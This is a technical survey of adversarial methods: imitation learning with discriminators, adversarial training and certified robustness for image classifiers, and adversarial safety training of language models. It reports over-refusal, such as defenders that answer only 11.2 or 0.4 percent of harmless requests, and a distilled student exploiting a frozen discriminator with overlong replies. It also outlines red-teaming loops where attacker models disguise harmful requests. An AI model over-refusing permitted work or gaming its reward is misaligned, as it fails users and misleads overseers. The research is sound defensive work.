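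The method still needs a discriminator to estimate the ratio in the first term. The convergence proof assumes that this estimate is perfect, which is also a standard assumption for adversarial methods. Arenz and Neumann acknowledge that their algorithm differs only modestly from its adversarial counterparts, and that a difference in performance may be hard to demonstrate. In their experiment on HalfCheetah, the new method made 10,000 policy updates before updating its critic, a network that estimates long-run reward, whereas a similar adversarial method, ValueDICE, worked best with one. They describe this as evidence that the method works differently, but don't claim a practical advantage.

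They also show that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a well-known method that Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, already used their bound. AIRL builds the policy into the discriminator, whose log-odds take the form $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. A trained $f$ approximates the first two terms of the expression above. When AIRL then updates the policy, it lets $\pi$ vary in the remaining term, which amounts to maximizing the bound. This explains why AIRL can recover a usable reward where GAIL ends with a constant.

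AIRL's better convergence guarantee hasn't made it a better imitator. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, it scored −121 on Ant, against 1,937 for behavioral cloning and −349 for random actions. Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's policy term hurt performance significantly, mainly because it worked badly with a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies. The convergence proof covers ideal discriminators and barely addresses such problems.

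### One function instead of two players

Inverse soft Q-learning, or IQ-Learn, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the discriminator altogether. It relies on the Q-function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterward, with a bonus for entropy. For a given $Q$, the value of a state and the best policy both follow from formulas:

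$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{\,Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

The reward follows too. It is what remains of $Q(s,a)$ after subtracting the value of the next state $s'$:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below one, discounts the future. Suppose $Q$ is 1 for left and 0 for right. The state's value is then 1.31, and the best policy goes left 73 percent of the time. If left leads to a state worth 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward for going left must be 0.55. The adversary's choice of reward and the learner's choice of policy have become two readings of one function, which leaves nobody to play against.

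Written this way, inverse reinforcement learning maximizes the expert's total reward minus the best total anyone could achieve, and that best total is just the value of the starting state:

$$\max_Q\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

Regrouping the $V$ terms by time step leaves $\gamma^t\,(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t))$ at each step, which equals $\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. The change of variables on its own therefore gives only behavioral cloning, with later steps counting for less. IQ-Learn also penalizes large implied rewards, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that follow it, so the learner uses information about where actions lead that cloning ignores.

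ValueDICE uses a related substitution but, as Arenz and Neumann point out, keeps the policy as a separate player and so still has a saddle point. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, IQ-Learn's sum over actions becomes an integral with no simple answer. A policy network has to approximate it, which brings back a second learner, though not an opponent. Chirra and colleagues describe both methods' results as mixed, with adversarial methods often doing as well or better.

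When costs are linear in the features, the worst cost points along the gap between the learner's average features and the expert's. Successor feature matching makes this exact solution practical for large problems. To estimate how the learner's actions affect its average features, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024), train a network to predict successor features, the discounted total of each feature that the policy will collect from a given state onward. Multiplying these predictions by the gap shows which actions would shrink it, and an ordinary reinforcement learning update then makes the policy favor those actions. The method doesn't need a record of the expert's actions, so it can be used where cloning can't. Like all feature matching, it depends on features that capture what the expert was doing.

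### How badly do cloning errors compound?

The usual argument against cloning is a bound on its errors. Suppose a cloned policy errs on 1 percent of the expert's states and an episode lasts 100 steps. One mistake may lead the policy to unfamiliar states, where it may err at every later step. The standard bound on the expected number of mistakes is the error rate times the square of the number of steps, or $0.01\times100^2=100$. A policy that errs on 1 percent of the states it reaches itself makes $0.01\times100=1$ mistake on average.

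The contrast of 100 against 1 overstates the difference somewhat. A 100-step episode can't contain more than 100 mistakes, so the bound for cloning is uninformative here. If the first mistake in an episode makes every later step a mistake too, the expected number of mistakes is about 37. The 1 percent also refers to errors on different states in the two cases. A researcher can measure errors on the expert's states from recordings alone, but lowering errors on the learner's own states requires interaction with the environment or an expert who will answer questions about new states.

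Foster, Block and Misra question the comparison itself in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). The classical bound limits the harm that follows from a given per-step error rate, whereas they ask how much harm remains after training on a given number of complete demonstrations. The log loss used in cloning adds up over the steps of a demonstration, because the probability of a whole sequence of actions is the product of the individual probabilities. Training with it therefore brings the learner's distribution over whole episodes close to the expert's. If the total reward of an episode has a fixed range, the loss in reward depends on that closeness, with no extra factor for episode length.

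Longer demonstrations also contain more examples, and the classical comparison does not account for how these help cloning. The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the class of candidate policies does not become more complex as episodes get longer. Foster and colleagues show that, under these conditions, even methods with access to the expert during training cannot in general do better than cloning without further assumptions.

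Robots may not meet those conditions. *The Pitfalls Of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems with continuous actions where small disturbances die out by themselves, which should make imitation easy. It proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator can still make errors in use that are larger than its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the length of the task. This applies to every method that learns only from expert data, so replacing cloning with a cleverer offline algorithm doesn't help. The two results are compatible because an imitator choosing among a few discrete actions can pick exactly the expert's action, while one choosing a joint force will nearly always be slightly off.

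### What the benchmarks found

Orsini and colleagues ran the largest study of adversarial imitation, training more than 500,000 agents with over 50 design choices. Their results suggest that the choice of algorithm matters less than the literature implies. How they scaled the robots' observations often mattered more than which reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm they used. Standard regularization methods from supervised learning often worked as well as methods designed for adversarial training. Starting from a cloned policy helped little, because the untrained discriminator quickly ruined it. The best settings for machine-generated demonstrations, which the field mostly uses for testing, were often not the best for human ones.

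All of these agents had a discriminator, so the study can't show whether to use one. The first version of *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) addressed that question and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods. The best performer was generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), which replaces the discriminator with a fixed measure of similarity. GMMIL rewards the learner for behavior that is more similar to the expert's than to its own recent behavior. But the computation this requires grows with the number of expert steps multiplied by the number of learner steps, so large sets of demonstrations require a lot of computation.

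People still cite that recommendation, but the revised version of 2023 reversed it. Arulkumaran and Lillrank rebuilt all the methods on a more data-efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, which reuses old experience, and gave each method 30 trials to find good settings. They then trained ten agents per task with the best settings. GAIL now came out ahead overall. The table gives the scores of GAIL, cloning and two methods that need no trained discriminator:

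| Demonstrations | Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Behavioral cloning | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |
| 5 | GAIL | 5,439 | 11,239 | 3,518 | 5,110 |
| 5 | PWIL | 3,168 | 10,776 | 3,530 | 3,679 |
| 5 | AdRIL | 1,192 | 37 | 3,584 | 169 |
| 25 | Behavioral cloning | 4,698 | 5,551 | 3,272 | 4,956 |
| 25 | GAIL | 5,558 | 11,392 | 3,468 | 5,056 |
| 25 | PWIL | 5,040 | 10,786 | 3,418 | 3,855 |
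| 25 | AdRIL | 5,246 | 11,244 | 3,580 | 4,963 |

Primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL) pairs each of the learner's steps with nearby expert steps that haven't been used up, and gives more reward the closer the match. AdRIL, from Swamy and colleagues, has "adversarial" in its full name but replaces the trained discriminator with a formula. The formula gives expert steps a fixed positive reward, the learner's current steps zero, and steps from its earlier versions a small negative reward.

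The table separates the effect of the discriminator from the effect of practice, both of which people tend to credit to the adversary. GAIL uses a discriminator and lets the learner practice, here for a million steps, while cloning does neither. PWIL lets the learner practice without a discriminator. With five demonstrations, PWIL achieves all of GAIL's improvement over cloning on Hopper, nearly all of it on HalfCheetah, about two thirds on Walker2D and about half on Ant. So practice explains much of GAIL's advantage, and the discriminator seems to add something on the harder cases.

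With 25 demonstrations, the choice of method matters little except on HalfCheetah. AdRIL scores about the same as GAIL on all four robots. Cloning, which involves no practice, comes within 6 percent of GAIL on Hopper and Walker2D but still gets only half of GAIL's score on HalfCheetah.

The reversal is partly due to GMMIL, which won in the first version but did very badly in the second, scoring 575 on Ant with five demonstrations. Arulkumaran and Lillrank had made it work with the older kind of reinforcement learning, and they suspect that reusing old experience causes some fundamental problem for it. GAIL's score also reflects years of improvements by researchers, including the large study by Orsini and colleagues. It is hard to say how well PWIL would do after the same amount of work.

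The older experiments also favored GAIL by using incomplete demonstrations. Ho and Ermon, like many researchers after them, kept only some of the steps from each demonstration to make the task harder. Arulkumaran and Lillrank point out that this isn't the same as having fewer demonstrations, and that cloning does better with complete ones. Recording a demonstration is usually the part that takes the most effort, so throwing away most of its steps makes little practical sense.

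On this evidence, a discriminator is worth using when demonstrations are scarce, the agent can practice easily and safely, and actions are continuous. It can also learn from recordings that show only states, but so can successor feature matching. A developer with plenty of demonstrations should try cloning first, and one with a moderate number should try AdRIL, which is simpler and faster than GAIL but can collapse if one setting is wrong. PWIL needs more computation as demonstrations accumulate, because it compares every new step with the expert's data.

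### Better rewards from the same discriminator

Recent work has tried to make the adversarial version easier to train. Chirra and colleagues, in October 2025, left the discriminator alone and looked for a better way to turn its estimate into a reward. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of existing reward functions as computer code, along with their results, and wrote new functions that combined them. The researchers trained a policy with each candidate and kept those whose behavior came closest to the expert's. After 200 candidates and three hours on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, the best function was

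$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\big(\tanh(x)+1\big)$$

where $x$ is the log of the ratio between expert and learner visits. It rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. For a pair that learner and expert visit equally often, it gives 0.25, and at $x=-1.8$, which is typical of nearly random play, it gives 0.004. GAIL's reward at the same two points is 0.69 and 0.15, so bad play still earns over a fifth of what expert-like play does. GAIL's reward also has no upper limit, which may add to its instability.

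On the game used for the search, the new function cut the distance to the expert's behavior by 20 percent compared with GAIL and raised the score by 12.5 percent. It also did better on average on two other games and on simulated robots not used in the search. The gain depends on how the discriminator is regularized. The new function beat GAIL under three of five regularization settings and lost under the other two, one of which was no regularization. It has no convergence guarantee, and Chirra and colleagues compared it only with other adversarial reward functions. Its rewards are never negative, so a learner can still gain by prolonging an episode, although much less than before if it plays badly.

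### Adversarial imitation in language models

Language models start out as behavioral clones. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of one). Tokens are discrete and a model can match them exactly, so Foster and colleagues' theory fits language models much better than robots. The theory may help explain why simple cloning has worked so well with text.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch et al., 2024) adapts IQ-Learn to fine-tuning language models. The resulting method combines cloning with a term that ties together the values of successive tokens, and it needs no discriminator. It gave better results than cloning alone, mainly by keeping the model's answers more varied at a given level of quality.

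Discriminators have come back into use for distillation, the training of a small "student" model on a stronger "teacher". A company that sells access to a model usually reveals only its text and not the probabilities behind each token. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the student write its own reply to each prompt and trains a discriminator to give the teacher's reply a higher score. The discriminator's scores then serve as the student's reward in reinforcement learning. A student with 14 billion parameters came close to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of chat replies, and the method consistently beat cloning the teacher's text.

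That experiment also shows a benefit of adversarial training that the robot benchmarks don't measure. When the researchers trained a discriminator once and then froze it, the student learned to exploit the discriminator's mistakes, and its replies grew far too long. A discriminator that kept training prevented this because it could learn to recognize the overlong replies as the student's. Continuing to train the discriminator is therefore an alternative to the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy, as long as its training keeps pace with the student's.

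*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai and Provilkov, 2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning. Reinforcement learning works well on problems whose answers a program can check, but many tasks have good example answers and no checker. The paper trains a discriminator to pick out the expert's answer when given both the expert's and the model's, and rewards the model for fooling it. This beat other methods that use no checker on number puzzles, mathematics and poetry, though it took several techniques to keep training stable. The discriminators in both language-model experiments reward resemblance to the expert's answers, so a model can also earn reward for copying a mistake that the expert makes consistently.

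## Training against worst-case perturbations, and proving robustness instead

In imitation learning, practice alone explained much of the benefit credited to the adversary, but there is no such easy substitute for adversarial training in image robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way to read handwritten digits. It got 99.2 percent right, but only 6.4 percent after a single-step attack on each image. A network trained against attacks got 98.8 percent right on unaltered digits and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack they tried.

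Digits are an easy case. Most later work uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Each color value runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may usually shift every value by up to 8.

### Searching for the worst change

The minimax objective calls for the most damaging perturbation (a small change to the input) within that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual way to look for it, starts from a random perturbation and repeats

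$$\delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta_t,y)\Big)$$

Each step moves every color value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the clipping pulls back any value that has moved by more than $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 levels each, then updated the network as if the attacked images were ordinary training examples. Danskin's theorem justifies this update by showing that following the gradient downhill at the true worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

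To test the search, Mądry and colleagues attacked five images from 100,000 random starting points each. The searches ended at points that were far apart but had almost equally high loss. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will find much higher loss, though they acknowledge that an isolated higher maximum could exist. They also found that robustness requires a larger network. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

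On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.2 percent accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training gave 87.3 percent on clean images and 45.8 percent under a 20-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 56.1 percent under a one-step attack, so a tester who used only that attack would have overestimated its accuracy under the stronger one by about ten points.

### When the search is too weak

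A weak attack does more damage in training than in testing. Suppose the loss rises until a color value has shifted by 3 levels, then falls, and is lower at 8 levels than at the start. An attack that takes one step of 8 skips the peak and fails to raise the loss. An attack that takes steps of 2 reaches 2, then 4, then turns back and stays near the peak. If a network is trained only against the one-step attack, its loss surface can take this shape, which lowers the training loss without making the network more robust.

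Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed how completely this can happen. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different inner searches and tested all of them with a 50-step attack:

| Inner search during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| One step of 8 levels from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
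| One step of 10 levels from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| One step of 16 levels from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

The 16-level step always moves a value to the edge of the permitted range, so the network trains only on perturbations at the edge and adapts to those. Shorter steps from random starts land in varied places. Wong and colleagues conclude that the random start makes one-step training as good as PGD. That holds in comparison with the 45.8 percent that Mądry and colleagues had published, but the seven-step run by Wong's team scored 4.6 points higher than the team's best one-step run.

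Training against a one-step attack can lead to "catastrophic overfitting", a sudden collapse to zero in accuracy against multi-step attacks. In the run plotted in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against the one-step training attack jumped around the 13th pass through the data, while accuracy against a ten-step attack crashed. A developer who measured only accuracy against the training attack would have seen an improvement. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points toward perturbations that fool the network. Those perturbations still exist, which is why *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls masking an incomplete defense.

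Random starts only postponed the problem to larger perturbations. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested models with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. One-step training with a random start scored 35.77 percent at a limit of 8 levels and zero at 10, while the paper's own fast method scored 42.43 percent and 25.89 percent. Under a 50-step PGD attack, the paper's method appeared to reach 51.31 percent at 8 levels.

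By November 2026 the fast methods had improved, but they still needed monitoring. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a one-step method that collapsed in half its runs. With an added guard, it did not collapse in any of its four runs and scored 50.45 percent under AutoAttack. In the paper's comparison, only a multi-step method that used several times as much compute did better.

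Gradient masking can also come from a defense's design. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a classifier that randomly processes each image before classifying it. Its loss surface was so spiky that an ordinary gradient attack was unlikely to succeed. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother. Two existing tests for masking would have given strong evidence that the defense's original evaluation was unreliable.

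### The price in accuracy, data and computing

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled in the missing comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard:

| Images and permitted change | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Average clean accuracy lost |
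|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs. The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design, although for about half of the models Bunzel had to use a similar design instead. Counting only exact matches lowers the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points.

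Better models lose less accuracy on clean images when trained for robustness, but they still lose some. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65 percent on clean images, while the best ordinary model scores 99.5 percent, so the robust models make more than twelve times as many mistakes. Whether the robustness is worth those extra mistakes depends on how often anyone attacks the system.

How well adversarial training works also depends on when it stops. In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on new images tends to keep improving as training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that accuracy on attacked images instead gets worse after a point. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first cut in the size of the training updates, then climbed to 51.4 percent while the training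 loss kept falling. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7 to 85.5 percent. They call this robust overfitting. It happens even when training uses a strong attack, because the network fits the particular training images too closely, whereas in catastrophic overfitting it fits a weak attack.

Early stopping, the oldest remedy, worked best. It means keeping the version of the model that did best before the decline. With early stopping, the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 43.2 percent, while TRADES, a later method regarded as a substantial advance, had reported 43.4 percent. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping could match the gains of almost every recent improvement on PGD training.

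More data has helped much more than more sophisticated loss functions. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues added 50 million images from a generative model to the CIFAR-10 training set. Their network's accuracy under a 40-step attack rose from 56.9 percent with real images alone to 73.8 percent when nine in ten training images were generated. They did not use early stopping and kept the final version of the network.

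### A ceiling near 75 percent, so far

With a longer run of the same recipe, Wu and colleagues reached 95.76 percent accuracy on clean images and 74.97 percent under AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, whose newest entries date from 2024, scores 93.6 and 75.28 percent on the same measures. So even the best of these models misclassify about a quarter of the images when an attacker can make changes of at most 8 levels. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues reached only 44.07 percent under attack.

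Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether scale would close the gap. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality, and fitted curves that predict robustness from network size, data and image quality. Their best model, trained on 300 million images, scored 74 percent, and the curves level off near 90 percent. A ten-step attack already makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Reaching the 90 percent level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times what their best model used.

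That is a long extrapolation, and a better training method could change the result. Their other finding points to a limit that is harder to overcome. They showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people too would get only about 90 percent right on attacked images. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. To get a perfect score on this benchmark, a network would therefore have to label some images "horse" even though they no longer look like horses. The human study was small, but it suggests that the set of permitted changes $S$, which everything else in the formula depends on, is slightly wrong even for this toy problem.

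### Robust to one kind of change

All of these scores assume an attacker who can only shift color values within a fixed limit. Some robustness carries over to other attacks, as the digit network of Mądry and colleagues also resisted attacks that were limited in the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each value. But its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the per-value limit exceeded the one used in training.

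When two kinds of perturbation are less similar, training against one can help little against the other, or even hurt. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against elastic deformations, which stretch and warp an image, transferred poorly to some other attacks and sometimes made the network more vulnerable to them. *Auto-ART* (2026) recommends attacking a model under several measures of perturbation size, because testing with only one can miss the model's worst failures.

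*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that for one simple task, a classifier cannot be robust to both small noise and small shifts of the image. Each input has one reliable feature in a known position and many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the reliable feature withstands small noise, but an attacker who shifts the image by up to 3 pixels can move that feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the others. A classifier that ignores those positions is safe from shifts, but it must then add up the weak features, and small noise on all of them at once can reverse the total. Real images are more complicated, so the proof shows only that such a conflict can occur.

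### Proof by adding noise

Randomized smoothing gives up the search altogether. It starts with any classifier $f$ and builds a new one that adds random noise to the input many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move an input without changing that answer. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the certified radius is

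$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on how often $f$ returns the top class and $p_B$ is an upper bound on how often it returns any other. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With only two classes, the formula reduces to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the top class wins at least 90 percent of the time, the radius is $0.5\times1.28$, or about 0.64. At 99 percent it is 1.16.

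In the two-class proof, the noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and at least 90 percent of the cloud lies where $f$ answers "cat". An attacker shifts the whole cloud. The worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, with the remaining 10 percent of the cloud beyond it. That boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the center, a distance of 0.64. Any shorter shift leaves the center on the "cat" side, so "cat" keeps its majority. No larger radius can be proved from these probabilities alone.

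Smoothing avoids the fragility that Robey and colleagues found in classifiers trained on random changes, because it also adds noise when it classifies and the noise is much larger than the attacks it guards against. For a standard ImageNet input with about 150,000 color values, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. The base classifier has to recognize images under this noise, but it can learn to do so through ordinary training on noisy images, without an adversary.

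There are costs when the system is running. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the program has to estimate it from many noisy copies of each input. The certificate then holds with high probability instead of certainty. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues got these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

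| Radius | Correct with a certificate | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The radius is a length, measured with color values on a scale from 0 to 1. A length of 1.0 allows a change of the full 255 levels in one value, or of 8 levels in each of a thousand values. Spread over all 150,000 values, a length of 3.0 allows about 2 levels each. Adversarially trained ImageNet models are tested against changes of up to 4 levels per value, and the average one in Bunzel's survey still gets 46.7 percent right. The comparison is a little unfair to smoothing, because its figures are older and because the other models have only been tested with a search for attacks, which can miss some. But it gives an idea of how much robustness a developer gives up to get a proof.

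### Bounding the network itself

Certified training trains a network so that its robustness can be proved. In one common version, a program replaces each input value with the range it could take under attack and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could produce. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the answer. Training lowers the worst loss these ranges allow.

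The ranges always contain the true values, but they are too wide. Suppose an input value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons each copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0. A program that tracks each neuron's range separately has to allow for one copy being 0.6 while the other is 0.4, so it reports a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, these overestimates accumulate until the bound is useless, unless training keeps the network simple enough to bound tightly.

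More exact methods avoid the overestimates by fully checking the cases, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the numbers that neurons output). Those networks also needed training that limited what they could express. The looser methods had not scaled to ImageNet either. In 2020, Wong and colleagues judged that provable guarantees still fell short of the robustness that adversarial training appeared to achieve.

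Smoothing and certified training share two further limits. First, they prove only that the model's answer stays the same, which doesn't help if the answer was wrong to begin with or if the perturbation turned the picture into something else, as with the tenth of attacked images that people no longer gave their old label. Second, the proof covers only the perturbations specified in advance. A small rotation changes many pixels by large amounts, so a certificate for small pixel changes usually won't cover it.

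### From pixels to activations

A language model can't take a small step from one word to the next in the way that a pixel gets slightly brighter. According to Liu and colleagues, some earlier attempts to search for hostile text during training needed hours for a single attack. One way around this is to perturb numbers inside the model. Every token enters as an embedding, a list of numbers, and training can apply gradient attacks to those. Latent adversarial training goes deeper and perturbs the activations of the middle layers:

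$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(\theta,\,h(x)+\delta,\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $h(x)$ stands for the activations that a harmful request $x$ produces, and $y$ is a safe reply. The inner search looks for a perturbation that makes the model answer harmfully, and the outer step trains the model to refuse anyway. Developers normally mix in harmless requests with helpful replies so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

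Training against perturbed activations is appealing because one perturbation may represent many hostile prompts, including ones nobody has thought of. But a perturbation may also correspond to no possible prompt, and then the model gives up helpfulness to resist something that can't happen. Searching for perturbations takes less compute than searching for text, but it still takes some. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce this compute by finding attacks on a smaller copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons, and by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

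Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, work on the same activations without an attacker. On harmful text, training pushes the model's activations away from the original model's, to stop it from continuing a harmful answer coherently. On harmless text, training keeps the activations close to the original model's. Both targets come from a frozen copy of the original model, so there is no inner maximization. The hope is that every successful attack, whatever its wording, has to produce the harmful activations that training has disrupted.

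Liu and colleagues compared the two methods with their own, Self-RedTeam, which trains against a language-model attacker. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful reply to disguised harmful requests, how often it answered XSTest's 250 harmless requests, which are worded to look dangerous, and how often it won an automatic comparison of chat quality.

| Model | Training | Harmful replies | Harmless requests answered | Chat win rate |
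|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 23.7% | 92.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Latent adversarial | 6.2% | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Circuit breakers | 10.7% | 93.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 8.0% | 94.8% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 30.3% | 94.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Latent adversarial | 6.2% | 55.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Circuit breakers | 29.7% | 95.2% | 35.5% |
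| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 17.2% | 96.4% | 35.8% |

Latent adversarial training gave the fewest harmful replies on both models, but the Llama model trained this way answered only one of 250 harmless XSTest requests, which no developer would accept. Oddly, the same model answered 82 percent of the harmless requests in another test, which imitate the style of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). So it had not simply learned to refuse everything, and that training run may have been flawed.

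Liu and colleagues describe circuit breakers as preserving capability but adding little safety. Their results support this for Qwen, where circuit breakers changed almost nothing. But on Llama, circuit breakers cut harmful replies by more than half without reducing helpfulness. They also beat Self-RedTeam on two of the other jailbreak tests, scoring 5.0 percent against 21.3 percent on one and 10.5 percent against 13.8 percent on the other (lower is better).

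This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and may be unfair to the other two. Liu and colleagues themselves say that both depend on which layers a developer modifies, and a poor choice for Qwen could explain why circuit breakers had no effect there. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which promotes another method, found much milder over-refusal on the slightly older Llama-3-8B: 28.5 percent for latent adversarial training, 16.5 percent for circuit breakers and 29.0 percent for its own method. The models and tests differ, so these results don't refute the 0.4 percent figure, but they make it hard to believe that latent adversarial training always does that much harm.

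The harmful requests in Liu and colleagues' table also came from a fixed set. An adaptive attack might get past circuit breakers on Llama much more than 10.7 percent of the time, just as a 50-step attack reduced the accuracy of some image classifiers trained against one-step attacks to zero.

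## Attacker and defender language models, and a cooperative alternative

A perturbed activation may correspond to no possible prompt, but a language model that writes attacks always produces text that a user could type. Paulus and colleagues describe the standard way to train a chatbot with such an attacker, which is a loop:

1. Train the attacker to write prompts that make the current chatbot misbehave.
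2. Fine-tune the chatbot to handle those prompts.
3. Go back to step 1, until the results stop improving.

Jaques (2025), in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, points out that this suits large organizations, because the red team can hand over a list of attacks and the production team can add it to the usual training data without changing much else. The weakness, in Jaques's view, is that an attacker facing a fixed model keeps finding the same few exploits.

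The loop can also make a model far too cautious. The LifelongSA method alternates between training an attacker and a defender for two rounds. Paulus and colleagues tested its defender on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, many of them disguised with tricks that real users have tried on chatbots. The defender gave a harmful reply to 0.1 percent of the disguised harmful requests but answered only 11.2 percent of the harmless requests written in the same style.

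Newer methods shorten the rounds. MAGIC alternates between training the defender and training the attacker, freezing one while the other learns. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame update both players at every training step.

### One model on both sides

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a single language model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. One game goes as follows:

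1. The attacker receives a plain request and rewrites it. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent, or a harmless one look suspicious.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten request, not the attacker's reasoning, and replies.
3. A classifier called WildGuard judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.
4. These three labels determine both players' scores, and an update to the shared parameters makes high-scoring text more likely in each role.

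The plain requests come from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. The attacker gets a small extra reward if its rewrite of a harmful request is still harmful, or its rewrite of a harmless one still harmless. Both players also get a small reward for following the required format. Because the two roles pull the same parameters in opposite directions, Liu and colleagues normalize each role's scores separately, a step they found critical.

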